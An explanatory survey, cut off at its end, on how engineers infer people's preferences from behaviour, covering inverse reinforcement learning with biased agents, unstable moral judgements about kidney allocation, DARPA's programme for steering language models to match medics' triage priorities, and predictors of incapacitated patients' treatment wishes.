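Their examples take place on a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. Her route makes little sense whether she prefers the café or doughnuts, because the other doughnut branch was closer to where she started. Beth walks to the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop she would otherwise pass.

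In the model, both routes result from hyperbolic discounting, a way to describe why people make plans and later abandon them. It divides the value of something d days away by 1 + k × d, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23 and $110 in 31 days as $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100. Alice doesn't foresee this change of mind near the doughnuts, but Beth does and keeps away.

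A false belief could also explain Beth's walk. If the noodle shop was closed and she didn't know it, she may have been heading there and then settled for the café. The program calculates how probable each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise is, given the route. In one test, the same person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, and the program put the probability that they preferred the café at 59%. A version that made no allowance for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

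Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had seen earlier trips suggesting that the walker liked the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another experiment, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and for each route their three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three.

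Another 50 people saw the three meals, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café. With so few participants, this can't be distinguished from an even split. It still suggests that many people don't simply count choices, since the person had chosen the doughnut shop for two of the three meals.

Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no real preferences that could show whether the program or the participants were right. The experiments show that the program interprets behaviour much as people do, which is useful if people interpret it well. The program would at least allow for the possibility that the yard driver, like Beth, goes the long way round to avoid stopping.

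### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more data would not be enough to choose between such explanations. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her skill, false beliefs and biases. Observers see only the policy that the two produce together.

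Even if the engineers knew the driver's whole policy, including what she would do in situations she has never met, they could not rule out any reward function. Further observation would tell them nothing new. Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly her driving, such as one that ignores the reward and always drives as she does.

The table lists three pairs of this artificial kind and a more sensible one. All four fit the driver's behaviour perfectly, but they lead to quite different instructions for the vehicle.

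| How she plans | What she wants | What the vehicle should do |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly: she always takes the action with the highest reward | One point for each thing she in fact does, nothing for anything else | Copy her, including the long way round |
| Indifferently: she drives this way whatever she wants | Nothing | Anything, since no route is better than another |
| Perversely: she always takes the action with the lowest reward | To lose a point for each thing she in fact does | Anything except what she does |
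| Sensibly, but believing that the short road is closed | Quick and safe deliveries | Take the short road |

An obvious test is to tell her that the short road is open. If she switches to it, most people would conclude that she had been mistaken. But her full policy already includes what she would do on hearing the news, so the three artificial pairs predict the switch as well. To conclude that she was mistaken, the engineers have to assume that people act more in line with their aims when they know more. That assumption is very plausible, but the engineers can't observe it.

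When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a fitting pair needs only one more short instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, to produce the driver's policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three artificial pairs can be built from the policy with only a few more lines of code, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

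Simplicity also doesn't help distinguish a pair from its mirror image, in which the reward function is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and they add very little to the program. The mirror image of the sensible pair is a driver who wants slow and dangerous deliveries but acts to make them fast and safe.

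These steps are proved for any reasonable programming language. The claim that the sensible pair is much more complex than the artificial ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much a sensible account has to contain. For example, it would have to include both the fact that irrelevant suggestions affect what people will pay and the reason this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, so even a complete record of behaviour leaves many choices open.

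If the conjecture is true, simplicity favours the wrong explanations. If it is false, the sensible pair roughly ties with them, so simplicity still doesn't pick it out. The tie is rough because the proofs ignore differences of a few lines of code. A strict preference for shorter programs might break the tie either way, but there is no reason to think it would favour the right explanation.

Whatever the vehicle does, some reward function both fits the driver's behaviour and makes the vehicle's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

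Yet people work out each other's aims every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which aims are likely and what counts as acting reasonably. They compare their result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. So engineers can reach a sensible conclusion about the driver if they add such assumptions. The replies to the argument differ mainly in which ones they add.

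Knowing how a person decides, as well as what they do, could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who chooses to call. She may want the money and have worked out that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that his cards are better. These opposite aims lead to the same call. Someone who could read her decision procedure would see whether it uses the odds or his manner. With a real person, the observer would first need to know which brain processes represent the odds, so this approach needs assumptions too.

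### Learning a person's biases where her aim is known

If engineers know what someone wants in one task, they can see how she falls short of it, and then allow for the same failings in a task where her aim is unknown. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around small grids where some squares gave rewards and others penalties. One simulated person planned perfectly. One gave in to temptation and another avoided it, as Alice and Beth did. The others looked only a short way ahead, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version.

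The researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 grids with known rewards to plan as the simulated person did. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour on 1,000 other grids. To score these inferred rewards, they calculated how much real reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing them, as a share of the maximum possible.

They compared this method with networks trained to plan either perfectly or with softmax noise. They also tried a method that needs no known rewards. It starts with a network that plans perfectly and then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Finally, they replaced the network with an exact planning formula. The table gives averages over the six simulated people and over their noisy versions.

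| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes softmax noise | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns the person's planning from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts from perfect planning and adjusts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact formula that assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning someone's biases helped far less than using a neural network hurt, because the network only approximates good planning. They based this on the person who planned perfectly, for whom the exact formula scored 98% and the learned planner 87%. With noisy people the learned planner did far better than the exact formula, so the method looks more promising for real people than their conclusion suggests. But an exact formula that properly allowed for noise might have narrowed that gap.

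The fourth method shows how much a normative assumption can affect performance. When the researchers removed the starting point of perfect planning, the method's score fell from 86% overall to about 3%. Without it, the program had no basis for determining whether the person was seeking the rewards or avoiding them, which is the mirror-image problem again.

Learning biases from known aims requires assuming that a person plans the same way in both tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different rules of thumb for different tasks. The yard's engineers could give the driver a timed test course and tell her to finish it as fast as is safe. They would learn something about how she judges distances but little about why she avoids the short road, because the course would have no friends or old repair notices on it.

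The engineers also have to be right about the aim they treat as known. In professional tennis, for example, a server presumably wants to win the game. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, calculated the best direction for each serve and found that most elite servers could win significantly more often by serving differently. Rawat and Rust explain that treating the aim as known allowed the researchers to estimate what the servers believed about their own serves. But the researchers had to assume that winning the current game was all that counted, so a player who saved a favourite serve for a more important game later would also look mistaken.

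### Assuming that certain patterns are mistakes

Engineers can decide in advance which patterns of behaviour count as errors instead of learning a person's biases. Evans and colleagues did this when they treated a switch from the café to the doughnuts as temptation. Psychologists have documented many such patterns that engineers could use.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works through the nights and still finishes late. The best explanation is that students underestimate how long papers take. A program that allowed only for impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and could then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

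Biased behaviour can reveal more about someone's aims than rational behaviour would, provided the observer assumes the right bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person stands near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from the move which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. If the yard driver is known to be overconfident, a risky manoeuvre shows which delivery she thought was urgent.

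In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which engineers set a limit on how far each observed person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, without naming any particular bias. The method keeps every reward function under which everyone stays within their limits. Observing another person can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and Kim and colleagues proved that under certain conditions it narrows to the right rewards even if nobody observed was close to perfect.

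The conclusion depends mostly on the limits. Suppose speed alone is one candidate for the driver's aim, and taking the long way loses 8% of what the fastest driver would achieve. If the engineers set her limit at 5%, the method rules out speed alone, and her detour must reflect something she wants. If they set it at 10%, speed alone stays in the set of possible aims, and the detour may be a mistake. A limit that is too strict can exclude her real aim. The set also always contains a reward function that scores every action equally, because no action can fall short of it. This function resembles the driver in the table who wants nothing, and Kim and colleagues need extra criteria to exclude it.

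### What the driver would want if she were informed and rested

Engineers could also ask what the driver would want if she knew the relevant facts, had slept well and had thought the matter over. Some philosophers define a person's good in roughly this way. Peter Railton, for example, defines it as what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of the person would want their actual self to want.

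In this account, the system should follow the idealised person's advice rather than copy what she would do. A driver who could safely take a tight gap when rested might advise her tired self to go round it. The distinction matters even more for a machine. Engineers should ask what she would want a vehicle that has cameras but cannot hear to do, which may be more cautious than anything she would do herself.

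The proposal gives the expected answer in the simple case. If the driver goes the long way only because she wrongly thinks the short road is closed, her informed self would tell the vehicle to take the short road. The philosophical objections are more serious when the information could change what she cares about as well as what she believes.

One objection is that someone has to decide which conditions are ideal. The driver may decide that the long way is worth the extra minute if the engineers show her film of accidents involving pedestrians, and that it isn't if they show her the cost of late deliveries. Showing her everything doesn't obviously help, because vivid information can sway people more than it should. Anyone who calls one set of conditions ideal has already decided which influences on her count as errors.

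David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that one person could be fully informed in the way these accounts require. To compare different lives, an adviser would have to know what each is like for the person living it, and having lived one may spoil the ability to appreciate another. An adviser who managed this might also be so different from the actual person that it is unclear why the adviser's wishes should count. The objection seems far-fetched for a decision about a delivery route, but it is stronger for decisions about medical treatment or care in old age, where people's values may change with experience.

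A more practical difficulty is that nobody can consult the idealised driver. Engineers would have to predict her advice from a model of how the actual driver reasons, and such a model is a planner, with all the problems that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Engineers can come closer to that advice by giving the actual driver the facts, letting her rest and then asking her.

A person's answers about her own values may depend on how she is asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their values differently when the order of the questions changes. They also cite a study by Slovic and Tversky of a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about which choices were rational. When the researchers argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds. Reflection may have improved their judgement, or they may only have given in to a persuasive experimenter.

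### Changed judgements about who should get a kidney

Studies of kidney allocation have measured how often people's moral judgements change when nobody is trying to persuade them. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The 30 participants in one study and the 82 in another took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeatedly showed them some of the same pairs of patients, changing the order of the details to make the pairs harder to recognise.

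When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals also stuck to their own answers, about 99% of the time in the second study. On controversial pairs, participants departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time on average. Participants in the second study also had to confirm each choice and could press a button to go back, but they did so in fewer than 2% of trials. So most of the choices that people later contradicted did not seem like slips to them at the time, and a confirmation prompt would miss most of the instability.

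Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in up to eight respects, such as the years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when they found the choice hard and when they considered more of the patients' details.

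The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, but people differed a good deal in how they changed.

About half of the participants had a fairly stable pattern of answers, and over the sessions they tended to rely on fewer of the patients' details. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, which fit the recorded choices equally well. These participants may have got tired and fallen back on whatever seemed most important, in which case a system should follow their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices, in which case it should follow the later ones.

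Another 153 people gave unstable answers and also kept changing how much weight they put on each detail. They may have been answering partly at random, or judging each case on its own merits without trying to be consistent. Systems trained on an individual's choices had error rates 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group. In three of four tests, predictions for this group also got worse as more time passed since the training session.

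Programmers can adapt their training methods to changing answers, but each method assumes one explanation of the change. Giving more weight to recent choices makes sense if people have changed their minds, but it would also treat choices made out of tiredness as considered views. Averaging over all the sessions removes noise, but if someone sincerely changed their view, the result would be a compromise they never held. The participants were members of the public judging invented patients over a couple of weeks, so the figures may not apply to transplant doctors. Changes in a doctor's choices would probably also be hard to interpret, because the records don't include her reasons either.

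Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. The yard's engineers should do so, since the driver may just tell them she thought the short road was closed. Her reply is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it as much as to her driving. The engineers have to assume that she knows her reasons and reports them honestly. That assumption is good when the reason is a belief about a road, which she can easily put into words, but much weaker for the practised skills that she can't describe.

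## Matching one person's judgement where no answer is correct

Suppose the engineers ask the yard driver why she takes the long way to building C. She says she knows the short road is open but wants people to be able to walk along it without watching for trucks. A colleague with the same facts and as much experience takes the short road because he thinks a late delivery matters more. Neither has made a mistake, and no record of outcomes would show which of them is right. Engineers who build a vehicle to replace her can only check whether it makes the same trade-off between walkers and delays as she does.

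DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds research on such decisions where lives are at stake. Its programme In the Moment began with battlefield triage, in which a medic who can't treat everyone decides whom to treat first. In its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA asked for machines that could take over such decisions with no human involved at the time. It was interested in decisions with no right answer, which trusted people have to make quickly with too few resources and often disagree about.

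Engineers normally test a system by counting its errors, but they can't do this when nobody agrees on what counts as an error. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes an alternative from medical imaging. Radiologists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers accept a program's edge if it falls within the spread of theirs. DARPA planned to compare a machine's decisions with those of trusted medics in the same way. A program could still pass this test if it made an error that all the experts make.

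The agency would then show medics a set of decisions without saying which came from a machine, and ask whom they would let decide for them. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024), who managed the programme, defines trust as this willingness to let another decide, and contrasts it with the error rates on which engineers usually base trust.

### Measuring a medic's priorities

The researchers describe each medic by a few attributes, which are stable tendencies that might explain why experts disagree. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues used four of them in the programme's main evaluation. Merit focus is how far a medic ranks casualties by their moral responsibility for what happened, for example by treating a victim before an injured attacker. Affiliation focus is how far a medic favours casualties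 from their own unit. Personal safety is how much weight a medic gives to the danger they would face in treating someone. Search or stay is the tendency to look for more casualties instead of staying with those already found.

Researchers measure these attributes by asking medics to make choices in written scenarios. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) also used personality questionnaires. They describe each attribute by a distribution instead of a single score, to show how much a medic's choices vary from case to case. A medic who always slightly favours her own unit therefore gets a different profile from one who usually ignores units but occasionally favours hers strongly.

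Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per medic for each scenario, but they asked fewer and smoothed the answers into a distribution. Smoothing can't replace the missing answers. If a medic would choose their own unit's casualty 70% of the time, an estimate from ten questions could easily fall anywhere from 40% to 100%, while one from forty would usually fall between 56% and 84%.

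The programme has used more than one score for how well a system matches a medic. The simplest compares averages. Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, start from scenarios in which every possible choice has a value for the attribute. With these values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their score is

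match = 1 − (difference between the average value of the system's choices and the target value)

Suppose a medic's target for affiliation focus is 0.5. A system that picks her unit's casualty in half the cases and the outsider in the other half averages 0.5 and gets a perfect score of 1, even if it favours her unit in exactly the cases where she would not. Cohn and colleagues compare whole distributions using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. This comparison detects a system whose choices vary too much or too little, but it would also miss one that favours her unit as often as she does but in different cases.

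### Setting a language model to the same values

The software company Kitware builds decision systems for the programme from language models, which read a written scenario and reply with a choice. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios to test whether such models can be steered towards each of six attributes: sticking to protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert (favouring patients who behaved well) and utilitarianism.

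In one scenario, the only paramedic in a rural area is loading a patient into an ambulance with room for one. She learns that he is an armed robber and that the shop clerk he shot is nearby, in equally serious condition. Driving off with the robber counts as high on continuing care, the tendency to stay with a current patient, and unloading him to take the clerk counts as low.

Hu and colleagues did not retrain the models. They added instructions that defined an attribute and described how someone high or low on it behaves. They then collected five answers with the instructions for the target and five with the instructions for its opposite, and in effect scored each choice by

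score = times chosen with the target instructions − times chosen with the opposite instructions

Suppose the target is high fairness. The model picks option A three times and option B twice with the high-fairness instructions, and picks A all five times with the low-fairness instructions. Subtracting the low-fairness counts from the high-fairness counts gives A a score of 3 − 5 = −2 and B a score of 2 − 0 = 2, so the system chooses B, even though the model picked A more often under both sets of instructions. The subtraction removes the model's general tendency to pick A and keeps the effect of the instructions.

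The best model, a version of Meta's Llama 2, chose the option with the right label about 50% of the time without instructions, 76 to 80% with them, and 83 to 86% with both instructions and voting. Collecting five answers with only the target instructions brought no improvement, so the gain from voting came from subtracting the opposite answers. Another model, Falcon, hardly responded to steering.

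These figures measure agreement with the researchers who wrote the scenarios and deliberately made the labels obvious. They don't show that a model can match a real medic, who has a position on every attribute at once. In the ambulance scenario, Llama 2 was set to high continuing care and correctly chose to take the robber. But its answer also included the argument that a paramedic shouldn't judge whether patients deserve care. That is a view about moral desert, for which nobody had set a value.

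Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, revised the scenarios, which contained frequent errors, and expanded the set to 200. Their method makes the language model fill in a table before it decides. The model lists the options and the facts that bear on each, such as how badly a patient is hurt and who the patient is. It then gives each fact a weight that suits the target, and the method drops any weight close to zero. If the target is fairness, this should remove the patient's identity but keep the severity of the injury. The method chooses the option with the highest weighted total, and the model writes an explanation from the table.

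The result is a weighted sum like the ones psychologists fitted to clinicians' judgements, except that the language model makes up the weights. People who checked each step found the extraction of facts reliable, but saw the most room for improvement in the weighting and filtering, the steps that express a person's values. The table shows how often two OpenAI models chose the option that fitted the target.

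| Model | Method | High targets | Low targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Direct answer | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4 | DecisionFlow | 77.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 88.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | Majority of three answers | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 68.0% |

Both models lean strongly towards the high end of the attributes, so people at the low end are harder to match. Even with DecisionFlow, GPT-4o failed to match the target in about a third of the cases where the target was low. Chen and colleagues compared DecisionFlow with a simple majority vote that did not subtract opposite answers, so the table doesn't show whether it is better than the full voting method.

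Adams and colleagues reduced the influence of such leanings by having the language model rate the options instead of choosing between them. After seeing a few rated examples, the model rates how strongly each option expresses the attribute, from 0 to 100. A simple calculation then picks the option whose rating is closest to the target. In one scenario, a medic must decide whether to treat a soldier from their own unit or an enemy soldier first. For favouring one's own group, the model rates treating the comrade first 100 and treating the enemy first 0. With a target of 90, the system chooses the comrade because 100 is closer to 90. This method improved the average match score by 31% over an unsteered model.

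Using numbers should also help with people who aren't extreme. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) applied the voting method to choosing an insurance plan for three invented customers: one who avoids all risk, one who accepts it readily and one in between. GPT-5, GPT-4 and an older kind of program that looks up similar past cases each chose the right plan about 89% of the time. The language models were nearly perfect for the two extreme customers but much worse for the moderate one, for whom the older program did better.

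Mainali and colleagues suspect that it is hard to describe moderate risk tolerance without borrowing from the descriptions of the extremes. The voting may have added to the problem, because for the moderate customer it subtracted the answers given for both extreme customers. This would count against a plan that she and one of them both preferred. The three customers are fictional, and a neural network determined which plans suited them, so the study tests whether a system can follow a profile but not whether the profile describes a real person.

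### Whether medics trust a system that decides as they do

McVay and colleagues tested the match on 75 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and an army division in Hawaii, and reported results for 64. Each participant first answered the questions that measure the attributes. The researchers then picked the language model settings that matched that person best and worst. Participants saw decisions made under both settings and by an unsteered baseline, and rated how much they trusted each system.

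Participants tended to trust a system more when it matched them better. The correlation was .22 when the match concerned one attribute and .23 when it concerned several. The relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak, and the match accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the better-matched of two randomly chosen systems would get the higher trust rating about 57% of the time. The design may have inflated the correlation, since the researchers deliberately included the worst available match.

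When participants had to delegate to either the matched system or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. This result is much stronger than the weak correlation, but the two are compatible. Some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, which weakens a correlation across people but doesn't affect one person's choice between two systems. A forced choice also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. The medics therefore clearly preferred the system that decided as they did, but they may not have trusted it very much.

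The 85% matches the goal for the programme's second phase, up from 60%, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. However, the system was compared with an unsteered language model, and a medic might still prefer an experienced colleague to either. No patient depended on the participants' choices, either. The contractor CACI ran the evaluation. DARPA (2023) lists CACI separately from the companies that build the systems, but two of Kitware's researchers are among the evaluation's authors.

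People with no medical knowledge also trust decisions that agree with their own. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave triage scenarios to 263 untrained civilians. The odds of a higher trust rating were 87% greater when the system had made the same choice as the participant. Explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the system, so they seemed to strengthen existing trust more than create it. The civilians can't have been recognising good triage, which suggests that some of the medics' trust was also a response to agreement itself.

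### Virtual reality and cyber defence

A medic may choose differently with casualties screaming nearby than when reading about them at a desk, so McVay and colleagues also put participants through a virtual-reality emergency in which they could move around and act freely. The written answers predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, who they evacuated, how they labelled patients' priority and how they responded to a threat. This supports the assumption that the questions measure lasting tendencies. But the experiment tests only the description of the medic, and a system could still fail to turn that description into the right decisions. McVay and colleagues don't report how large the effects were.

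British researchers ran a similar trial at two military sites in October 2025, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. They tested medics at a desk and then in virtual reality, and asked them whether they would delegate to a lead medic whose decisions either matched or clashed with their own. The medics learned only afterwards that an AI system had produced the lead medic's decisions.

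Hiding the machine from the medics stops general distrust of AI from affecting their answers, but it also means that the trial measures their willingness to delegate to a person who thinks as they do. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Bigman and Gray that found people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine and war, so medics who knew they were delegating to a machine might have been less willing to do so.

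DARPA originally planned the second phase for emergencies with many casualties, but when it began in April 2025, the programme also moved into cyber defence. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) explains that defenders have to balance keeping data secret (confidentiality), keeping it accurate (integrity) and keeping systems running (availability). For example, an analyst who suspects an intruder in a hospital's network could disconnect the network, which would protect patients' records but stop doctors from reading them.

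Affiliation focus and merit focus have no obvious counterpart in that decision, so the researchers need new attributes as well as new scenarios. Kitware's systems now also predict which attributes matter in a given case. The move should make it clearer whether the general method works there too, even if the measurements don't apply.

### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Doctors face a related problem when a patient can no longer decide. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. Doctors can continue to feed her artificially or let her die. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

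Medicine alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on how she would have valued such a life. The person who decides for her, called the surrogate, is usually expected to choose as she would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviews studies in which healthy people or patients answered questions about imagined situations and their surrogates predicted the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen themselves did no better.

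Surprisingly, the review also found no benefit from having discussed the patient's wishes beforehand, though individual studies differ. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a small 1994 study in which predictions were clearly better when such a discussion had taken place. The paper also reports prediction accuracy ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

In 2014 the bioethicists Rid and Wendler proposed using a statistical model to predict what treatment a particular patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to survey many people about their treatment wishes and base the predictions on characteristics such as age, education and religion. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working version based on machine learning. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people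 in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped.

One model was trained on demographic facts, one on information that hospitals are likely to have, and one on richer personal information. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three did better than the participants' partners. The comparison with partners is more informative than the comparison with the earlier review, where accuracy was only slightly lower, at 68%, but the people and questions were different. How useful 70.6% accuracy is also depends on how many people want resuscitation. If 65% did, a program that always predicted yes would be right 65% of the time.

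Some critics object that predicting a woman's wishes from her age and religion ignores her own reasons. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose training a language model on her own writing or other information about her. They have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype, but they point out that Starke and Jox, two researchers who had doubted whether the technology was good enough, went on to develop the Swiss predictor.

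Developers also have to decide what the model should predict. A group that planned a resuscitation predictor at a university hospital described this problem on a BMJ blog. Hospital records show which patients had an order not to resuscitate, but the group wasn't sure whether to predict those orders or what the patients would have wanted.

The difference could affect some groups more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have such orders, because of both cultural differences and historical mistrust. A model trained on the records would learn to predict more often that they would want resuscitation. As with the driver's detour, the records don't show the reason for the choice. The prediction would match the wishes of a patient who values every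 chance of life, but it may misrepresent one who refused the order only because she feared that doctors would neglect her.

Nobody can fully check a prediction about a patient who has lost the ability to decide. If she dies, she can't be asked, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability. However, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so a model that perfectly reproduced a patient's earlier answers could still be wrong about what she would choose now.

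Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that avoids much of this problem. The model could draft a living will while the person is still well, and she could correct it. Her family could then rely on her own approval instead of an accuracy figure.

### Which preferences a system should copy

The main criticism of matching is that it can reproduce favouritism. In the scenario with the enemy soldier, the rules of engagement tell medics to treat American and other casualties neutrally. The unsteered model followed the rule and treated the enemy first, but it broke the rule when set to match a medic who favours their own side. Adams and colleagues call this attribute "ingroup bias", and McVay and colleagues measure much the same tendency as affiliation focus. *ALIGN* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model set to reward good behaviour gives priority to a person who tried to stop a thief,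 even though the thief's injuries are worse.

Supporters can reply that these differences between competent people are legitimate. If experts disagree and no answer is correct, a machine that always gives the same answer only imposes its developers' values. DARPA made this point about driverless cars, whose developers set the acceptable level of risk long before anyone rides in one.

The reply works well for search or stay, because two good medics can reasonably disagree about when to look for more casualties, and a unit may want a system that handles this as its own medic would. It works badly for favouritism, because the casualty who has to wait never agreed to the medic's preference. A patient predictor can copy unusual values with less risk of injustice, because it copies the values of the person whose life is at stake, whereas in triage people other than the medic bear most of the consequences.

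Someone therefore has to decide which attributes a system may copy at all. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) makes this point about any model that users can steer. The rules that bind human medics are a reasonable place to start. If a medic may not put her comrades first, a machine that acts for her shouldn't either, even if doing so would closely match her judgement. Similarly, a driver in the yard might always let her friends' forklifts unload first, but the factory has no reason to build that preference into the vehicle.

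A medic has good reason, for their own safety, not to cross open ground under fire. A machine deciding in the medic's place has no body to protect, so it should copy this caution only if it is directing people who could be shot.

The other criticism is that a trusted system can be wrong. DARPA answers that the system's decisions have no right answer, but disagreement alone doesn't prove this. New York's bail judges also disagreed, and court records showed that many of their decisions were mistaken even by the judges' own aims. Some disagreements in triage are probably also about facts, such as how long a patient with internal bleeding can wait. A system could match a medic's values exactly and still misjudge how long the patient has, and the match score would not reveal the error.

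*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that people who delegate to a system should consider how accurate its beliefs are and what it can do, as well as whether it shares their values. In the Moment mainly measures whether values are shared. That measure is useful for choosing between systems that are equally good at medicine, but a medic who relied on it alone might choose a system that shares their values over a more competent one.

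Medics could inspect their own profiles before a machine uses them, much as a patient could correct a draft living will. *Position* (2026), a paper on allocating kidneys, considers a system that users can modify and that reasons as they would want to, given enough time and information. A medic who sees that she scores 90 for favouring her own unit may accept that or ask for 50. If she asks for 50, the system will match her actual choices less well, so it will look worse on the programme's score.

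## Acting in situations nobody planned for

Engineers can record how a driver brakes or ask a medic whom she would treat first, but only in situations that someone has thought of. A factory's automated vehicle should also act sensibly if a hot-air balloon comes down in front of the loading bay. No instruction, recording or test covers that, so the vehicle needs a more general basis for deciding what to do.

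### Why there will always be surprises

Marron and colleagues give five reasons why engineers can't foresee everything. People will invent things after a vehicle leaves the factory, and its owner may not install the updates that deal with them. Developers ignore some unlikely events to save time and money, and rely on people nearby to help. A successful product ends up in places its developers know nothing about. In a busy environment, people, machines and conditions can combine in more ways than any testing tool can check. Finally, attackers look for the weaknesses that developers did not prepare for.

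More money would help systems handle unlikely events and unfamiliar places. It would do little to prepare them for future inventions, and attackers who find one weakness fixed will look for another.

Rare events also add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thousand kinds of odd event can happen in the yard, each on one trip in 100,000. Something odd then happens on about one trip in 100. If engineers record 10,000 trips, they will see only about 95 of the thousand kinds, and the vehicle will still meet an unrecorded kind on about one trip in 110. Recording ten times as many trips would reduce this only to about one trip in 270.

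### Competence that nobody writes down

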